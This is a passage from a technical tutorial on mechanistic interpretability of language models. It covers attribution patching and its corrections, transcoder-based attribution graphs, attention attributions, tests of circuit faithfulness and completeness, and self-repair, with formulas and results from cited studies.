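The GELU activation function illustrates the second rule. At an input of −0.75 its slope is almost exactly zero, so attribution patching predicts that changing the input has almost no effect. But raising the input to 1 raises the output by 1.01, an average slope of 0.58. The RelP coefficient is 0.23, so RelP predicts an effect, though one that is too small. For a ReLU the rule gives the same coefficient as the gradient, so RelP would not help in the toy network.

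Attribution patching and RelP were compared with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs from the indirect object task, in eight models. The table gives each method's correlation with the exact effects for four of these models, with attribution patching before the arrow and RelP after it.

| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
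| GPT-2 large | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

The improvement for MLP outputs is very large in the GPT-2 models and requires no extra compute. It is much smaller for attention outputs in most models, partly because attribution patching already did well there. In Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, RelP was better throughout but still far from accurate. Correlation is also a poor measure of the size of individual errors, and a few components with large effects can dominate it.

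Because RelP holds the normalisation constant, it would attribute almost no effect to readers such as entropy neurons, which act mainly through the final normalisation.

### A second-order correction

A gradient describes the slope of the output but not its curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate by including the curvature. Let $v$ be the change in a component's activation, $g$ the gradient of $y$ with respect to it, and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The exact effect is

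$$g\cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^\top H v + \text{remainder}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The corrected estimate adds the second, using one more backward pass to differentiate the number $g\cdot v$, which gives the vector $Hv$ without computing the whole Hessian. If the change is large, one can split it into $K$ smaller steps and apply the correction at each. The bound on the remaining error then falls in proportion to $1/K^2$.

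They tested the correction in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
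| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well on some tasks but hardly works on factual recall, where even five steps leave errors of about half the range. In Pythia-410M, a single correction doubled the error because the change was too large to estimate from the curvature at the starting point. With equal compute, the multi-step version was statistically tied with integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks and better on the other two.

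Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the component's own nonlinearity. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). If that is right, an exact $\Delta_c$ removes only a small part of the error. Another of their results is evidence against this, at least for MLP neurons. The correction reduced errors by 56 to 67 per cent when they patched a neuron before its activation function, but by only 2 to 7 per cent when they patched it afterwards. They attribute the small gain to the nearly linear response after the activation function, which suggests that the neuron's own nonlinearity contributes substantially to the error.

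They also define a reliability score, which divides the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\lvert v^\top H v\rvert}{2\,\lvert g\cdot v\rvert}$$

A score near 1 means that the curvature could cancel or double the estimate. For example, the previous-token head 4.11 in GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest exact effect on the indirect object task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised it to 12th. Across 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of those had such an error.

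The extra compute limits how useful this is for finding readers. Each component needs its own extra backward pass, and the reliability score requires the same pass as the correction. An exact patch takes one forward pass, which uses less compute. The score also assumes a smooth function. In the toy network, the second derivative is zero at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so the score is zero and both wrong estimates look reliable. Transcoders and sparse autoencoders often use a ReLU, so the same problem can arise in practice.

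### Correcting estimates with a few exact patches

Exact patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt, the errors for most components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, first ranks the components by the size of their estimated effects and divides them into eight equal groups. It patches a few from each group exactly, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates of all the unpatched components. It then uses the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

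They tested this correction on MLP neurons with 256 exact patches per layer, and compared it with using the same computing time only on the neurons with the largest estimates. The correction lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, 11 to 24 per cent in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-32B. On the indirect object task in Gemma, it took 7.9 times as long without the correction to reduce the total error to 1 per cent of the total effect.

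The sample has to represent the components that remain. When the median error came from the components with the largest estimates instead, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues studied attention heads in two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They measured each head's average error on some prompts and used it to correct the head's estimated average effect on others. This cut the error by 75 to 79 per cent on factual recall, where the second-order correction had achieved little in other models. It raised the error by 52 per cent on the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B, and brought no clear gain on subject-verb agreement. Where the correction helped, it had to be used on between 500 and 2,700 prompts before it saved as much computation as the measurements had required.

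These corrections are more useful for measuring effects than for finding readers. Adding the same number to all unpatched estimates leaves their order unchanged. In Gemma, patching the neurons with the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten most important neurons with or without the correction. The shift would also give nonzero scores to components that do not read the direction and should score zero.

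### Screen, flag and patch exactly

Among the reliable ways to use gradients for a feature direction, using them to choose which components to patch takes the least compute. The following procedure computes each component's reading of the feature exactly and uses gradients only to estimate the downstream effects.

1. Run the base prompt and the source prompt, then run the base prompt again with the coordinate swapped. Run a backward pass from the logit difference in the base run and another in the swapped run, and save the gradient at every component's output.
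2. Compute $\Delta_c$ for every later component, treating the query, key and value of each head separately. Do this from the base run by adding $\delta d$ to the component's input, and from the swapped run by subtracting it. Discard components whose output does not change in either case.
3. Multiply each $\Delta_c$ by the gradient from the same run. Rank the components by the larger of their two scores in absolute value, and flag those for which the two runs imply very different effects.
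4. Patch the highest-ranked and the flagged components exactly, starting from both runs.
5. Patch all the remaining readers together. If the logit difference changes noticeably, split the group in half and repeat.

In the toy network, the output's direct edge scores 0.5 from both runs. Head A scores 0 from one run and 2 from the other, so step 3 flags it. Exact patching then gives its true effects, 1 and 2. Such a disagreement may come from a real interaction rather than an error in the estimate, but either is a good reason to patch the component.

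Step 5 is necessary because both gradients can be close to zero even when the effect between them is large. A later head may put all its attention on one token in the base run and on another in the swapped run. Its softmax is flat in both runs, so a reader that causes the switch would get a low score from both gradients. Patching the group will usually reveal such a reader, unless another member of the group cancels its effect. Kramár and colleagues check more thoroughly by patching many random subsets of the remaining components and calculating an upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed.

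For a swap after the fourth layer of GPT-2 small, the first three steps take about as much compute as ten forward passes for each pair of prompts. Patching 20 components from both runs adds 40 more passes, and the group test adds at least two. Testing every query, key, value and MLP layer exactly from both runs would take about 600 passes.

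## Attribution graphs: tracing the direction through a linearised model

Gradients can rank the components that read a direction, but each component's score combines its effects along every later route to the output. An attribution graph divides those routes into single steps. It shows which small parts of the model respond to the direction, which later parts respond to those, and so on up to the logits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced the method, which replaces the MLP layers with parts that affect each other's inputs linearly on any one prompt.

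### Replacing the MLP layers

The replacement for an MLP layer is a transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input $x$:

$$a = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

JumpReLU returns a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, and zero otherwise. Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one feature. Feature $j$ reads the stream through row $e_j$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and writes column $o_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, multiplied by its activation. Training penalises error in $\hat y$ and feature activity. The features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, and they contain all the MLP's nonlinearity, so only addition, attention and normalisation lie between the output of one feature and the input of the next.

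A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of its own layer only. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

Models often repeat or amplify a signal over several layers. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature at each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can use a single one, which shortens the paths through the graph. In the graph for an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one.

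Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoders for these models averaged 88 and 235 active features per token, respectively. They estimate that training takes about 210 H100 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and about 3,800 for the 9-billion-parameter version.

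### Making the model linear on one prompt

Transcoders are imperfect, and an error in one layer alters the input to the next. To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model and record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They add this difference back as a constant, called an error node. They also fix all attention weights and normalisation denominators at their recorded values. Every activation and logit on this prompt then exactly matches the original model's.

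A head with fixed attention weights only multiplies the stream by constant matrices. A feature's input, before JumpReLU, is therefore a linear function of what earlier features wrote. With per-layer transcoders, the edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; e_t \cdot (\bar J\, o_s)$$

where $\bar J$ is a Jacobian with the attention weights, denominators and MLP outputs frozen. It carries a change in the stream from the source to the target along the stream itself and through attention heads. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. With a cross-layer transcoder, one adds up such a product for every layer that $s$ writes to before $t$. Besides the features, the graph has nodes for the token embeddings, the errors and the logits.

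Suppose a transcoder feature replaces B in the toy network with $x = 1$, but writes 1.8 instead of 2. An error node then supplies the remaining 0.2.

| Source | Contribution to B's input | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, through the stream alone | 1 | 0.5 |
| Direction, through head A | 2 | 0 |
| B's bias | −1 | – |
| Feature that replaces B | – | 1.8 |
| Error node | – | 0.2 |
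| Sum | 2 | 2.5 |

Head A is not a node, because frozen heads are part of the edges. The graph has a single edge of weight 3 from the direction to B, which combines what B reads directly from the direction with what it reads from head A's output. To separate the two, we calculate the part that travels through the residual stream alone, where $\bar J$ contains only the rescaling. An edge between different token positions has no such part, since only attention heads move information between positions.

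The paper on *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for models with up to 14 billion parameters, describes each edge as an exact direct effect (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). This is correct for the effect on the target's input if all other features, the attention weights and the denominators stay fixed. The target's output can change by a different amount. For example, setting $x$ to 0 lowers B's input by 3, from 2 to −1, but lowers B's output by only 2.

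If $x$ starts at 0, B is inactive and the graph leaves it out, even though a swap could activate it. It is therefore best to build separate graphs for the base and source runs. Ameisen and colleagues had to do something similar in Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" features. They found the group by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

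A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale those entering each node so that they sum to one. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

gives the combined strength of all paths between each pair of nodes. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the logits, and then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Pruning discards features that read a direction without affecting the output, so a list of readers should come from the unpruned graph.

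### Entering a feature direction

The source and target of an edge do not have to be transcoder features. To make a direction $d$ the source, one uses $d$ in place of $o_s$ and the change in its coordinate, $\delta$, in place of the activation. To make it the target, one uses $d$ in place of $e_t$:

$$A_{d \to t} = \delta\; e_t \cdot (\bar J\, d), \qquad A_{s \to d} = a_s\; d \cdot (\bar J\, o_s)$$

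The first formula gives the features that respond to the direction, and the second gives the earlier features that wrote it. Because the frozen model is linear, carrying $\delta d$ forward once gives the edges to all later features. *circuit-tracer* supports a logit difference as the final target.

Per-layer transcoders are safer than cross-layer transcoders when the direction $d$ first appears partway through the model, for example in layer 8. With per-layer transcoders, everything earlier features contribute to later layers has to pass through the residual stream at layer 8, so a change there can reach every later reader. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in layer 3 may also write straight to the output of the MLP in layer 12. Even if the real MLP computes that output by reading $d$, the graph attributes the output to the layer 3 feature, and changing $d$ in layer 8 has no effect on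 it in the linearised model.

### An injected direction in Gemma 3

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) builds a graph whose source is an injected direction. The researchers computed a vector for each of 500 concepts, such as "bread", and added it to the residual stream of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 at layer 37 of 62. They asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It reported one in about 39 per cent of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. A vector for bread has no obvious connection to the word "yes", so some later component must convert the vector into that answer.

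Removing whole attention layers made little difference. The MLP in layer 45 mattered most. Replacing its output with its average from runs without an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent. Using transcoders and direct logit attribution, the researchers selected the 200 features that most favoured the answer "No". Resetting these to their values without an injection lowered detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Resetting the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had no such effect, another case of direct logit attribution selecting features that do not matter.

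Many of the "No" features, which the researchers call gates, are most active when nothing is injected and become less active whether the vector is added or subtracted. A single feature cannot produce this pattern alone, because its input only rises or only falls along any line. So the researchers looked for earlier features that respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. They found hundreds of thousands of these "evidence carriers", concentrated just after the injection. Removing them roughly doubled the activation of the strongest gate, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts.

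They then built the graph. Let $s$ be the strength of the injection, $L$ the output measure, and $\Delta L$ its total change as $s$ rises from 0 to its final value. The importance of feature $i$, and the weight of the edge from $i$ to a later feature $j$, are

$$\frac{1}{\Delta L}\int \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s}\,ds \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\Delta L}\int \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s}\,ds$$

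A feature is important only if the injection affects it and it affects the output. The integral averages the gradients over the whole injection, as in the integrated gradients method. Unlike the edges of Ameisen and colleagues, these weights include effects on attention, because the gradients pass through the softmax. However, the weights are not the exact effects of any one change. Computing the importance of all features takes about four forward passes per step of the integral, regardless of the number of features. Edges take an extra pass per node, so the researchers computed them only for the most important nodes.

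For "bread", food-related features and more general ones at layer 37 fed into evidence carriers in the middle layers. These converged on the same layer 45 gate that the ablations had identified. The researchers also trained a constant vector that raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts. Adding this vector suppressed the gate and moved most of the importance to layers 58 to 61. This happened for all 28 concepts they tested.

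The gates therefore read the injected vector indirectly, at least in part, by responding to the carriers' output. The experiments do not rule out that a gate also reads the vector directly. Sending the vector only to the input of the layer 45 MLP would test this. The carriers also show that a direction may have many readers. Removing all 441,000 carriers that the researchers had identified lowered detection from 38.6 to 13.8 per cent, but no small group of them was necessary or sufficient.

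### What frozen attention hides

A direction can affect the output by changing where a head attends. The graph has no edge for this effect because it freezes attention, treating the attention weights as constants. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues also froze attention when they tested their graphs with interventions, so those tests could not have revealed heads that read the direction this way.

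Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap with QK attributions. They use sparse autoencoders to write the stream at each position as a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ with activations $a_i$, plus a bias and an error. A head's score between positions $t$ and $s$ is then

$$x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_s = \sum_{i,j} a_i(t)\,a_j(s)\; v_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K v_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

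Each term pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. For a feature direction, substituting $\delta d$ for $a_i(t)\,v_i$ divides the change in score, calculated earlier from the weights, among the features at the other position.

We also need to know which heads carry an edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing autoencoder features at every layer, so each edge crosses only one attention layer and they can calculate each head's share of it. But edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear.

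In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the 3 to 10 per cent of heads that contributed most, and changed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only in those heads' query-key computation. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Since nothing else received the change, this is good evidence that the heads read the feature directly. The researchers needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they froze the other heads' attention, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

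In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The original graphs are misleading here because both show features at "banana" feeding into the features that decide the answer, with no clear sign that the colour matters. But different heads carry these edges, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it does not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query inputs of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The heads read the colour through their queries, so a graph with frozen attention cannot show that they read it.

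QK attributions explain a head's score for one position, but its attention also depends on the scores for all the others, so Kamath and colleagues still have to look for competing positions by hand. Another solution is to replace the attention layers as well. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool for such graphs of Qwen3-1.7B. The tool uses a method from the research group OpenMOSS that adds sparse attention features as nodes and lists the pairs of features that contribute to each node's attention.

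### How closely the graph matches the model

The local replacement model matches the original on its prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues ran a harder test without error nodes or frozen values. The best cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely token as the original in about half of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions.

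Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph cannot explain what caused them. In one comparison on a sentence from a patent document, 61 per cent of the input tokens' influence on the output avoided error nodes with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with only 37 per cent with per-layer transcoders. For a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that removing the error nodes from circuits built with sparse autoencoders severely disrupts the model.

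An error node can also hide a component that reads the direction. In the toy network, the error of 0.2 is part of B's response to $x$ and would disappear if $x$ were 0, but the graph treats it as a constant. If a transcoder misses all of an MLP's response to a direction, the graph has no edge from that direction to the MLP.

Researchers usually validate a graph by changing a feature in the original model and comparing the results with the edges. Ameisen and colleagues warn that, with attention frozen, this almost guarantees the expected effect on the next feature, because the edge was calculated from the same weights. Only the effects further along really test the graph. When they removed each feature in 20 graphs, the influence the graph assigned to a pair of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and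 the original. One layer later, the changes in activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged considerably over the following layers.

Freezing the other features during an intervention can also separate direct from indirect use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model has features for "accountant" that make it say "an" instead of "a". These features might act on the logit of "an" directly, or through later features that choose the article. Multiplying their activations by five greatly increased the probability of "an" in cases where a model had failed. With all other features frozen, the same change lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it, so most of the benefit came through later features.

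### Transcoders that learn a different computation

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately and still compute it in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrates this with a layer that returns the absolute value of each coordinate. A pair of neurons does this for each coordinate separately:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

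Transcoders trained on random inputs found these neurons. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training inputs the same point $p$, with ones in the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on $p$ and writes all three outputs, because training penalises one active feature less than three. In a graph for $p$, the first output would seem to depend on the second and third coordinates, which the real layer ignores when computing it.

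To fix this, Olah penalises the difference between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the real layer during training. In the real layer, changing one coordinate affects only one output, and the false feature violates this. The penalty removed the false feature in this example, but Olah does not expect a perfect match in language models, where neurons have several functions at once and blur the Jacobian.

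Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this in a network with a known circuit and attributes it to common sparsity penalties.

A small example shows why. Suppose that the MLP in layer 1 reads $x$ and writes $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the MLP in layer 2 reads only $m$ and writes $n = \mathrm{ReLU}(2m - 1)$. If $x$ is always 0 or 1 in the training data, then $m$ and $n$ both equal $x$. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both layers with a single feature that reads $x$ in layer 1 and writes both $m$ and $n$. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for an active feature is

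$$\tanh(c\,\lVert o \rVert\, a)$$

where $o$ joins together everything the feature writes to all layers. The single feature has an $o$ of length $\sqrt 2$ and costs $\tanh(\sqrt 2\,c)$, whereas two features of length 1 cost $2\tanh(c)$, which is always more. Training therefore favours the shortcut.

The resulting graph attributes $n$ to a feature that reads $x$ directly, but the real second MLP does not respond to $x$ unless the first one has written $m$. The graph also omits the second MLP's direct reading of $m$, since it has no edge from $m$ to any feature in layer 2. Path patching would reveal both mistakes. Changing $x$ only in the second MLP's input would leave $n$ unchanged, while changing $m$ there from 1 to 0 would remove $n$.

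Per-layer transcoders cannot take this shortcut, but they can still have the same problem. In layer 2 the stream contains both $x$ and $m$, which are always equal in the training data, so a feature that reads $x$ would predict $n$ as well as one that reads $m$.

The ICML paper has only preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had already described a possible example, the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the per-layer graph, "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two sets of features then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph reduces the "Copenhagen" chain to features in layer 1 and does not show this interaction. We don't know the model's real circuit, so we cannot tell which graph is closer to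 it.

Defenders of transcoders reply that transcoders have limited freedom to diverge from the original model, because they must reproduce every layer's output and not just the final prediction. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, where two that have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. This is a good argument for per-layer transcoders but a weaker one for cross-layer transcoders, since their features can skip the intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues accept that merging layers changes the causal structure, but argue that it makes graphs much easier to read and that a single missing feature is less likely to break a chain. Their interventions mostly had the expected effects, and per-layer transcoders were no better overall at predicting the effects of changes. However, the researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the range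 of layers with the largest effect, so these tests could easily miss an error about which layer reads which feature.

### Graphs built from neurons

Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids errors from transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neuron activations are about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of an MLP's output. Researchers had largely rejected neurons as nodes because they respond to many unrelated things and their circuits seemed too large. The paper attributes much of this problem to earlier comparisons, which had used the output coordinates.

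They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, choosing neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluating them on 40 others. About 200 neurons chosen by their RelP scores were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Replacing all the other neurons' activations with averages hardly changed the model's preference for the correct verb, while replacing the chosen neurons' activations removed almost all of it. These circuits were about as small as those made from autoencoder features. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step, here Texas, and could change the answer by altering them.

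Neuron graphs have no error nodes and need no training, and a neuron cannot take a shortcut past a layer. But the edges are less exact, because each neuron's nonlinearity now lies on the path and RelP treats part of it as a constant. This inexactness hardly matters for finding the direct readers of a direction, since one can recompute each neuron exactly with $\delta d$ added to its input. The graph is useful mainly for tracing effects downstream of those readers. Neurons may be harder to interpret, though. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder scored substantially better than neurons on interpretability, although they counted only neurons with activations above a threshold.

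*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the interpretation of attribution graphs by grouping neurons that depend on similar input tokens and affect similar logits, then having language models describe each group. Its graphs also stop gradients at the queries and keys, so they have no edge for a head that reads a direction only through those inputs.

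## Checking the list of readers

Scoring each component on a list of readers separately does not show whether the list as a whole accounts for the direction's effect. To check this, researchers swap the coordinate for the listed readers only, and then for all other readers. Both results can mislead if later components compensate for a missing reader, or if the results depend on what replaces the rest of the model.

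### Faithfulness and removal

Faithfulness is the share of an effect that survives when only the claimed components are left working. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the output measure, usually the logit difference. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the claimed set with everything else replaced, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. For a list of readers, a component counts as working if it receives the new coordinate.

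In the toy network, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises $y$ from 0 to 2.5. If only head A and the output receive the new coordinate, $y$ is 1.5, so the list of these two readers has a faithfulness of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The opposite test gives the new coordinate to every reader except those on the list and divides the resulting drop in $y$ by the same 2.5.

| Claimed readers | $y$ if only they receive $x=1$ | Faithfulness | $y$ if only the others receive it | Removal effect |
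|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| A and the output | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A list containing only A and the output has the largest possible removal effect here, even though it omits B. The omission shows up in the faithfulness score, which always equals one minus the removal effect of everything left off the list. A high score therefore means only that the unlisted components have little effect as a group.

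The two tests can differ greatly in real models. Replacing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference on the indirect object task by 3.68, while replacing only the 26-head circuit lowered it by 4.75, because the other heads push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the other heads and leaving the circuit intact lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so the circuit's faithfulness is (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68, or 0.61. The original study reported 87 per cent because it replaced the heads outside the circuit with averages instead of their activations on one corrupted prompt.

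Faithfulness can also fall below 0, or exceed 1 if the list omits components that work against the answer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that 17 of 59 circuits found with edge attribution patching (EAP) scored below 0.3 on the dataset they came from. Four of them did no better than the fully ablated model.

### Completeness and minimality

A faithful list may omit readers that duplicate the work of those on it. *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore also tested completeness. For every subset $K$ of the claimed set $C$, removing $K$ should have the same effect on the claimed set as on the whole model, so that

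$$\lvert m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)\rvert$$

stays small.

In the version of the toy network where B acts as an OR gate, levelling off at 1, the full effect of the swap is 1.5. If only A and the output receive the new coordinate, $y$ is still 1.5, so the list is perfectly faithful. But if we remove A from both the list and the whole network, the list gives 0.5, while the network still gives 1.5 because B reads $x$ directly. The gap of 1 shows that B is missing from the list.

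A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the original study tried only some of them, including random subsets and groups of heads with the same function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* searches for the missing components more directly, by removing the main set and then ranking the remaining components by how much the effect of removing each one has grown. The paper shows that measuring each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. On the indirect object task, the method recovered the known backup heads, and adding them closed much of the completeness gap.

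Minimality requires every reader on the list to matter in at least one context. In the network where B levels off, removing only B's direct reading changes nothing, but removing it after removing A's lowers $y$ by 1. B therefore meets the requirement, though it would fail a test that removed one reader at a time from the full list.

Mueller and colleagues note that earlier tests of minimality required manual analysis. Their benchmark instead measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them, so a method gets credit for finding small circuits that work. This helps compare methods, but it does not establish whether a particular component belongs on the list of readers.

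### Random sets, other tasks and new prompts

A list should also outperform random sets of the same size. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for evaluating circuits, compares each circuit with random subgraphs and with sets of the same size chosen by weight magnitude. For a list of readers, random components from the whole model are too weak a control, because many of them do not respond to the direction. A fairer control is a random set of unlisted components with nonzero $\Delta_c$, matched to the list by layer.

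Removing the components on a list can also damage the output because many tasks need them. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the task under study. In Qwen3-1.7B, heads ranked by EAP-IG were among the best at disrupting the intended task in four of five cases, but after the subtraction their scores were negative in three of the five. EAP-IG's top heads for different tasks also overlapped much more than exact patching's, which suggests that many were general-purpose.

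Finally, the list has to work on prompts that were not used to find the direction or its readers. The private test set for *MIB*'s indirect object task uses names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data. New words in the same templates are still a fairly easy test, so changing the templates' wording is worthwhile too.

### Self-repair

Self-repair is a change in later components' output that makes up for a removed component. Suppose a head reads a sentiment direction and adds 1 to the logit difference. If we undo its reading and a later head adds 0.8 more in response, the logit difference falls by only 0.2. The test of use then gives the first head a low score, although it adds five times that amount in the ordinary run.

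McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. On each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and recorded the fall in the logit of the model's preferred token. For most prompts and layers, this fall was smaller than the layer's direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers lose an input as well.

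Two kinds of response explained the difference. In the examples they examined, removing one attention layer led a later attention layer to contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, also lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the token was removed.

McGrath and colleagues then compared each attention layer's direct effect with the total change in later layers' direct effects when that layer was removed. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance in the downstream changes. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs that erased less, so the figure is not evidence that other heads took over. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the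 lost logit. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so self-repair does not require dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text, with a million tokens for most models. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

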